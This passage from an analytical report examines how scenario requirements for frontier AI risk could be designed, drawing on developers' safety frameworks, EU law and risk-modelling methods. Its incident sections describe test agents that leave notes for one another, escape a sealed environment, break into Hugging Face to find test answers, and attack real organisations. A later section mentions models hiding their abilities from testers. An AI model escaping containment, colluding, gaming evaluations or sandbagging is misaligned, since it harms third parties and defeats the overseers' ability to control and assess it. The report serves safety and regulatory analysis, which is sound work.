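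California's law concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. An agent that hacks another company without hurting anybody would probably fall well short of that. But the law explicitly covers the risks of models that a company uses only internally (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

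They also note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to promise little, much as managers in the banks' operational-risk workshops had a reason to choose the estimate that cost less.

### What developers have published

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues, who work for the AI safety organisation SaferAI, rated them on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One of the four parts of the rating, risk identification, measures whether a company explains which known risks it covers, how it looks for unknown ones, and how it works out the path from a model to a harm.

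| Company | Risk identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 34% |
| Meta | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 16% |
| G42 | 17% | 24% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 11% |
| Amazon | 11% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 18% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 8% |

The median score for risk identification is 16 per cent. A framework that combined the best answer from any company on each criterion would score 47 per cent.

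Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or chains of causes. One of Meta's scenarios describes a model automating every step of an attack on a company's well-protected network, with a goal such as demanding a ransom. No company published a probability or severity for any of its scenarios. All twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified. The car mechanics with the incomplete diagram also did badly at this. Most frameworks covered two to four familiar dangers, and few explained why they left out the others.

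The scores should be treated with some caution. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company that does careful work but writes little about it would score badly. They also gave credit for describing a process, whether or not it was good, and deliberately chose a demanding standard that no AI company had set out to meet. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. The ratings are still the best available evidence of what companies had committed to by late 2025. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, reach a similar view from the research literature. They describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

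Developers can also weaken their commitments. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded those thresholds in tests of hacking ability. xAI published the final framework a month later without the thresholds. The researchers don't establish why xAI removed them, but the sequence resembles Silicon Valley Bank's change to its interest-rate model.

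### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a sealed environment without direct internet access. Agents escaped, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and looked there for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI never meant to release.

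The company's technical report of August shows that the trouble had started two months earlier:

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared internal service, and got onto the internet through it | One team noticed |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the service | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it stopped working | Took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and restarted the tests |
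| 8–13 July | Found a new way out and broke into Hugging Face | Noticed suspicious activity on 19 July |

OpenAI does fairly well on coverage. It had built the sealed environment partly to prevent unauthorised network activity, so it had plainly considered that a model might try to reach the internet. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, treated cyberattacks as a main category, listed attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure among the possible harms, and included models undermining their safeguards as a research topic. The experts quoted by Tech Policy Press said the breach illustrated risks that policymakers had identified long before.

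OpenAI seems not to have planned for the more specific scenario in which many agents cooperate. It describes the breach as the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation, and advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. Collusion between models had been in the Code's catalogue of causes for a year. It had also been happening on OpenAI's own network since May, so by the end of June the company had a real case to plan from.

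The mechanism was also fairly ordinary. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to score, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on their improvised message board came from those 198. Training had made this worse, because models had sometimes earned rewards for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended. A hazard study of the test might well have listed "task cannot be solved", but it is less certain that the team would have traced the consequences as far as another company's servers.

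OpenAI gave the danger too little weight. The staff on call on 27 June knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board and to move through the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not grasp the significance of the message board. Similarly, the Israeli army's chief of staff had never heard of the attack plan that his own intelligence service held. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It doesn't report how many other alerts its staff dealt with that month, so it is hard to say how badly they misjudged this one.

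The risk of escape led to two precautions. The tests ran in a sealed environment, and in early July staff removed a shared password and blocked the weak points they knew about. These were not enough, and the agents got back onto the internet one day after the tests restarted, through a route that nobody had closed.

OpenAI had better protection, but used it only in its products. The company switched off several safeguards for the test because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. When it later repeated the test with the software and instructions that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to attack the infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. The version of the framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 similarly required adequate safeguards only before release for models with a "High" capability, and also during development for those with a "Critical" capability.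 The scenario had therefore led OpenAI to build a barrier for internal testing, but the company kept most of its other defences for release.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists two other victims, a customer of the computing company Modal Labs and an account on another service. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the Commission said in September it was looking into a separate incident from May, in which thousands of OpenAI agents allegedly took control of a German website.

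### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, the earliest from April, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) groups these runs into three incidents, each with a different victim.

In each case, Anthropic had given a Claude model a hacking exercise against an imaginary target and told it that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment. In one incident, the imaginary target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company and got into a database. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 real computers downloaded and ran within about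 an hour.

The agents in these incidents didn't have to break through a barrier, because none was in place. A scenario about a model that escapes through cunning would have directed attention to the barrier's strength, when developers needed to ask whether anyone had checked that it was there. A HAZOP team would take "network access", apply the guideword "more", and list a wrongly configured machine as the first cause. Anthropic says that checking internet access before each test and monitoring the test live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

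Anthropic's published framework gives limited evidence of what the company had foreseen. Its May 2025 policy set formal thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that automates AI research, but listed cyberattacks only as a capability to keep investigating. The company replaced that policy in February 2026, two months before the first incident, and its own explanation of the incidents is better evidence of what it expected by then. It writes that a test range with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk", and that it needs to change how it models such threats. That amounts to a failure of coverage if nobody had considered the danger, or of weighting if someone had considered it and dismissed it. Since nobody had acted on the scenario, the questions of uptake and effect don't arise.

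When the three models came across signs that their targets were real, the oldest carried on, the second reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

### Does the law reach internal tests?

The Commission began asking questions in the autumn. It is examining both companies over the hacks, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The topics include whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of. Such a request is not a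 finding against anyone, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* points out.

Formal investigations could follow in December 2026 or January 2027, and could end in fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December a Commission spokesperson would say only that officials were still assessing the replies.

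Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has a case, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. If they are right, the binding duty to assess systemic risks does not cover the testing in which the best-documented failures occurred.

The Commission can argue in reply that development isn't wholly exempt, because the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into a real company is certainly operating in such conditions, although a court might answer that neither developer meant to run a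 real-world test. Legal scholars had anticipated difficulties of this kind. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) examines the exceptions for scientific and for product-oriented research, and argues that in many cases the Act doesn't account for how AI research is done.

Whether the exemption applies may depend on the model. The case for it looks strongest for OpenAI's prototype, which was never going to be released, and weaker for any model already on sale in Europe at the time of the test.

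Despite the exemption, signatories to the Code undertake to manage risks throughout a model's life, including its development. But they only have to complete the full process, from listing risks to deciding whether those risks are acceptable, before they release a model or when events undermine an earlier assessment. During development, they need only run lighter tests at intervals. Even a very capable prototype might therefore never get its own scenarios if it isn't released.

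### How much can a handful of incidents establish?

Anthropic's figures show three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000, but the true rate is uncertain. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, three is compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 in that many runs (the 95 per cent range), a 14-fold spread. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because all three incidents came from the same misunderstanding with the same outside firm, which makes them closer to one failure with three victims than to three separate failures.

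Incidents have come to light at the companies that looked for them. Anthropic found the intrusion only by searching old records, and neither of the two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed it. A developer that has never done such a search will have no incidents to report, so ranking companies by the number they have disclosed would be a mistake.

Scoring the scenarios is harder still. "An AI system escapes" is so broad, and so familiar from fiction, that any list of AI dangers was likely to include it. Listing it deserves about as much credit as listing "total blackout" did for the European grid. A dated scenario in which test agents share a way to escape, or a contractor leaves a connection open, would deserve more. OpenAI and Anthropic may have written scenarios like these under Measure 2.2 and sent an account of them to the AI Office. If so, only the companies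 and the regulator can compare them with what happened.

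## How should scenario requirements for frontier AI be designed?

AI developers have been writing scenarios for a regulator for little more than a year, so anyone who wants better rules has to learn from banks, chemical plants and armies, though not all of their experience applies to AI.

### What carries over from other fields

AI scenarios go out of date unusually fast. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two hacking campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. A scenario from early 2025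 about a criminal directing an AI would have needed rewriting twice in eighteen months. The mortgage regulator OFHEO relied on a model about a decade out of date, but an AI developer using year-old scenarios could be just as far behind.

AI also has few past failures to learn from. Researchers could test bank scenarios against 43 crises, but there has been no AI catastrophe to test AI scenarios against. Public databases of AI incidents mostly depend on voluntary reports, so Ziosi and colleagues warn that they may contain the events that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or most serious ones.

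An AI model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it is being studied. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model hides its abilities, or testers fail to bring them out, every estimate based on the tests will be too low. An AI model could distort its results without anyone at the company knowing, whereas European banks knew when they were changing their models to get a better result.

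In other ways AI is easier to study. A developer can put the same model through the same test thousands of times, changing one safeguard at a time, whereas a supervisor can't rerun the 2008 crisis with better-capitalised banks. OpenAI directly measured the effect of the safeguards it uses in ChatGPT by repeating its test with them in place. The histories of Shell and the wargames mostly lack such measurements. Developers' logs also record near misses, though they are useful only if somebody reads them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts and report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that near misses are nevertheless poorly documented. Workshop participants suggested copying American aviation, where NASA collects safety reports because companies were reluctant to send them straight to a regulator.

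The lessons about people probably apply best to frontier AI, because managers at an AI company can put off a decision or prefer a comfortable estimate as easily as managers anywhere else. Those about probabilities apply less well, because estimating a failure rate requires a long record of similar machines, and developers replace their models too quickly to accumulate that record.

### Should the rules start with scenarios at all?

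Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, object that current tests of AI models rely on a limited set of harms chosen in advance. An engineer can draw a fault tree for a power grid because the grid has separate parts with known failure rates, but an AI model can't be divided that way and may fail in ways nobody has drawn. The paper compares the task to modelling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself". A regulator that accepts this objection might give up on scenarios and limit models' capabilities instead, or it might require defences that work whatever the cause of a failure, like the capital that helped banks through the pandemic.

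But both alternatives, thresholds and general defences, depend on scenarios more than they seem to. Google's threshold for hacking, for example, applies to a model that gives attackers "sufficient uplift" to cause severe harm. Deciding how much uplift is sufficient requires an account of who would attack whom and what stops them now. Jackson and colleagues find that companies' thresholds typically aren't grounded in such an account. General defences have a similar problem. OpenAI's sealed environment was one such defence, and agents got out through a shared service that someone might have noticed by tracing an escape step by step beforehand.

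Wisakanto and colleagues also keep scenarios. They start with the properties of the AI system and work towards written accounts of harm, so they disagree with other researchers mainly about where to look. Their objection applies most strongly to a rule that a developer can satisfy by listing the usual fears, and the Code's request for "appropriate" scenarios does little to prevent that.

### Putting numbers on a scenario

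Researchers have often worked on writing AI scenarios and on estimating risks as separate problems, according to Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The method that Murray and colleagues developed at SaferAI joins the two. They have mainly applied it to hacking. Their lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack produce 560 combinations, from which they choose a small set that is plausible, common in past data or likely to change a lot with AI. For each one they estimate

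yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

where the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step.

The team first fills this in for attackers who don't use AI. Experts then estimate how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular test problem but nothing harder. After repeating this for about five problems of increasing difficulty, the team can use a new model's test scores to estimate the risk from it. The experts also give ranges, which a computer combines into a range for the total.

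In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year. They get into the target's network 20 per cent of the time, then spread through it half the time, and then obtain a ransom half the time, so 5 per cent of attacks succeed. At $1 million per success, the damage is $50 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of getting in to 30 per cent, the damage triples to $150 million. In this model, the extra attempts contribute more to the increase than the extra skill does.

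To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, which is reassuring, but the check covered only that one reviewer.

The method's main weakness is that it ignores ways of attacking that aren't on its list. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term, the chance that an attack succeeds in some unlisted way. If an attacker has two listed ways in, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the total is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. A leak of another 10 per cent raises it to 27 per cent. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term matters but set it to zero for simplicity, whereas people who saw the incomplete diagram of car faults still gave "all other problems" some share. The team also accepts that its selection favours attacks that were common in the past,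 but thinks this may be justified when looking only a year ahead.

Jackson and colleagues propose using a *Bayesian network* to decide when a risk has crossed a threshold that calls for action, such as pausing a release. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows how one fact changes the probability of another. It can also account for shared causes, which the earlier calculation of escapes from a test environment left out.

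Suppose staff think there is a 10 per cent chance that agents under test have some way of sharing what they learn. If they do, the chance of an escape this month is 50 per cent, and otherwise it is 2 per cent (all invented). The overall chance is

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 6.8 per cent

A company might set a rule to stop testing when the estimated chance of an escape reaches 20 per cent. If an engineer then finds the agents' message board, the first step of the scenario has happened. Its probability becomes 100 per cent, the chance of an escape rises to 50 per cent, and the company must stop the test under its rule. OpenAI's staff made such a discovery in June 2026 but let the test continue.

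Standard Bayesian networks can't contain loops, so they are poor at representing contests in which defenders and attackers keep reacting to each other. They can also require many estimates, since a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 probabilities.

### Finding scenarios that nobody has written

Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. In their method, assessors work through a catalogue with four main headings: what the system can do, what it knows, what it can reach or connect to, and which parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine the highest plausible level while everything else stays the same, and look for new kinds of harm. They consider harm both from what the system does well and from its mistakes. They can then trace each path between the system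 and the harm in both directions.

This resembles a HAZOP with different guidewords. The question "What can it reach?" might have led a team to the shared service at OpenAI or the open internet connection at Anthropic. Assessors then give each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, which range from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion. Such wide bands avoid false precision but don't remove disagreement. The teams that studied the ammonia store would still have rated the truck's unloading arm several levels apart. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the work is expensive and subjective, and that assessors may focus on the catalogue's examples and miss more unusual risks.

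*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating the people who imagine catastrophes from the people who estimate their cost. The proposal is based on an exercise that a US government programme set for insurers. In the exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with a light wind from the south-west. Insurers had to estimate their losses, although nothing like this had ever happened.

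In the AI version, one group would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a group of underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat, with each round adding some events that had not been imagined before. Carpenter and colleagues show with a mathematical model that this process can improve on estimates based only on past events, and that keeping the two groups independent helps. They also expect the underwriters to curb excessive pessimism by giving implausible scenarios low odds.

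That part needs testing on people. Carpenter and colleagues favour narratives rich in causal detail, but professional forecasters have judged a detailed story more likely than one of its parts. Underwriters who read a gripping account of a pandemic might make the same mistake, even if they are independent. The exact event in a story is also almost impossible, since a bomb, for example, could go off on any street on any day. The underwriters therefore have to decide which wider class of events they are pricing, and two of them could reasonably choose very different classes.

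### No catastrophe to check against

Researchers haven't been able to back-test these proposals as they did bank stress tests, because the events the proposals concern haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper notes that showing a model is valid requires checking it against outcomes, but people build these models to avoid those outcomes. Even evidence about ordinary attacks is getting harder to use. As hackers adopt AI, researchers increasingly struggle to tell how much damage the same hackers would do without it, which is the baseline Murray and colleagues need.

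A slight change to a doubtful figure can also change the conclusions. Analysts can vary the figures one at a time to see which matter most, but a stable model can still be wrong. Most models assume that the steps in an attack are independent. If two steps each have a 10 per cent chance of working, that assumption puts the chance that both work at 1 per cent. If the same ability decides both, the chance could be as high as 10 per cent. This error is likely for AI, since an AI model that writes malicious software well is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections requires more guesswork, because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten.

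Workshop participants also warned that a risk model covering only some scenarios gives a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a developer choose between two safeguards, but it can't establish that an AI model is safe enough to release, which the Code requires developers to decide.

Developers can partly check their risk models. Researchers already run trials in which some novices attempt a hacking task with an AI model and others attempt it without. A developer could predict the result of such a trial and compare it with what happens, as Murray and colleagues hope to do. Several teams could also build separate risk models of the same risk. If they all find that one safeguard reduces the risk more than another, a developer can act on that without knowing which team's estimate of the total risk is right, though the teams may all have left out the same scenario.

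### How much a missing scenario matters

A simple calculation shows why omissions deserve so much attention. Suppose a developer's scenarios cover 60 per cent of the harm to be expected from its models, and its safeguards remove 90 per cent of the harm that is covered. The share that remains is

1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 46 per cent

Only 6 points of this come from safeguards that fail. The other 40 come from scenarios that nobody wrote. The alternatives compare as follows:

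| Change | Expected harm covered | Covered harm removed | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Much better safeguards | 60% | 99% | 41% |
| Perfect safeguards | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| Wider coverage | 80% | 90% | 28% |
| A general defence that also removes 30% of uncovered harm | 60% | 90% | 34% |

Each extra point of coverage removes 0.9 points of harm here, while each extra point of safeguard effectiveness removes 0.6. If coverage were 90 per cent and safeguards removed only half the harm, improving the safeguards would help more than extending coverage. The last row supports the case for general defences, because even a rather weak one removes more harm than perfecting the specific safeguards.

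In practice, coverage may be much harder to improve. A developer can double its number of scenarios and add almost no coverage if the new ones are variations on the old. No one knows the true level of coverage, either. If three of a developer's first five incidents matched a scenario it had already written, its coverage would appear to be 60 per cent. But with so few incidents, the true figure could be from about 15 to 95 per cent, even if they were a fair sample of future harm. Between 15 and 87 per cent of the harm would then remain.

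### Matching the rules to the failures

Regulators could add six requirements, each aimed at a failure that has occurred elsewhere. The support for them varies a good deal:

| Requirement | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write some of the scenarios | Companies overlook or play down their own weaknesses | Mostly analogy. Banks' projections showed bias, but nobody has shown that outside authors remove it |
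| Reverse stress tests | The official scenario misses the real weakness | Small experiments on pre-mortems, otherwise analogy |
| Exploratory scenarios without penalties | Companies adjust their answers | Some evidence from banks |
| Dated forecasts, scored against incidents | Vague scenarios fit almost anything | Strong experimental evidence over months, analogy over years |
| Triggers tied to named actions | Nobody acts on a warning | Analogy from case histories |
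| A margin for unlisted risks | Nobody thought of the cause | Experiments show that people neglect such causes, but the size of the margin rests on analogy |

Outside scenario authors can still depend on the developer, even if they work for someone else. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the "external" assessor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication. To reduce this dependence, a regulator could assign authors from a rotating list and pay them from a common fund. Workshop participants suggested that developers should build the basic risk model and outsiders should challenge and extend it. That seems sensible, because an outsider wouldn't know about a shared service inside OpenAI's network but, once told, might ask why it was there.

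In a reverse stress test, a developer would start from the outcome "our agent has broken into another company" and work back to possible causes. With this method, Anthropic's team might have identified the open internet connection within an hour, because it is the simplest explanation. The torpedo experiment with pre-mortems is the best reason to expect this method to work.

Exploratory scenarios would let the EU's AI Office put the same situation to every developer and compare the answers, as the Bank of England did with financial firms. *Designing Stress Scenarios* (Parlatore and Philippon, 2025) studies how to choose scenarios for banks, treating each one as a question that a supervisor uses to learn about hidden exposures before deciding what to do. The most useful scenario therefore depends on what the supervisor doesn't know and what it could change. Asking whether developers would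 survive a day without electricity teaches the regulator nothing if they are all sure to say yes. Asking how soon they would notice that a contractor had connected their test network to the internet would probably get very different answers, and the regulator could act on the bad ones. Developers should not be penalised for their answers, but that protection should not cover a developer that finds a serious weakness and leaves it alone.

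A dated forecast might give a 4 per cent chance that an agent under test will reach an outside system by 30 June 2027. One forecast proves little, but if developers made a hundred forecasts at 4 per cent and twelve of the predicted incidents happened, the regulator would know that the developers had been too optimistic. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide what counts as an incident. The forecasts would also have to cover small incidents as well as catastrophes, or there would be too few incidents to score the forecasts against.

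A trigger should name the event, the action and the person responsible. For example, "if agents communicate through any channel we did not provide, the engineer on call stops the test". Workshop participants generally wanted the risk model to be revised when new evidence appears, as well as on a schedule. Such evidence would include the release of a much more capable model or the failure of an important assumption. Noticing a failed assumption requires keeping a list of assumptions and checking it. Triggers will sometimes stop a harmless test, which delays a developer by a few days.

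A regulator could state that the Code's safety margin must also allow for scenarios nobody wrote, and reject any estimate that treats the risk from them as zero. Scored forecasts would eventually help to set the size of this allowance. Until then, any figure would be a guess, though almost certainly a better one than zero.

### Cost, secrecy and dangerous detail

Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. If a developer needed 20 models, and five experts worked half-time for a month on each, the work would take one person about four years (50 months). A frontier AI developer can afford this, but finding people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons is harder, and the work may need repeating after every major release. Requiring, for example, five scenarios that the developer updates promptly might be more useful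 than requiring fifty that it never revises.

Murray and colleagues also use AI models in place of experts. Estimates based on two similar sets of test problems differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but not that they are right. The workshop paper also raises a concern about circularity, since developers would rely on AI models to judge the danger from similar models.

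Developers also have reasons to keep scenarios secret. A scenario may reveal how a product works or be used against the company later. TEPCO's tsunami calculation became central evidence in years of litigation, and a company that had never done the calculation might have been easier to defend. Workshop participants therefore suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it. Without it, lawyers may advise developers to write down as little as possible. The protection should end if the developer does nothing about the risk, or it would excuse the inaction that the rules are meant to prevent.

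Some scenarios are dangerous to publish in full, because a detailed account of how someone could make a pathogen is partly a set of instructions. The workshop paper proposes several levels of disclosure, with general findings for the public and full details only for trusted technical bodies. The AI Office could keep the dated originals, let cleared outsiders score them after an incident, and publish the scores. Scenarios like those that would have helped in 2026 need far less secrecy. A scenario such as "The contractor left the connection open" gives an attacker very little information, and other developers could have used it to check their own connections the same day.
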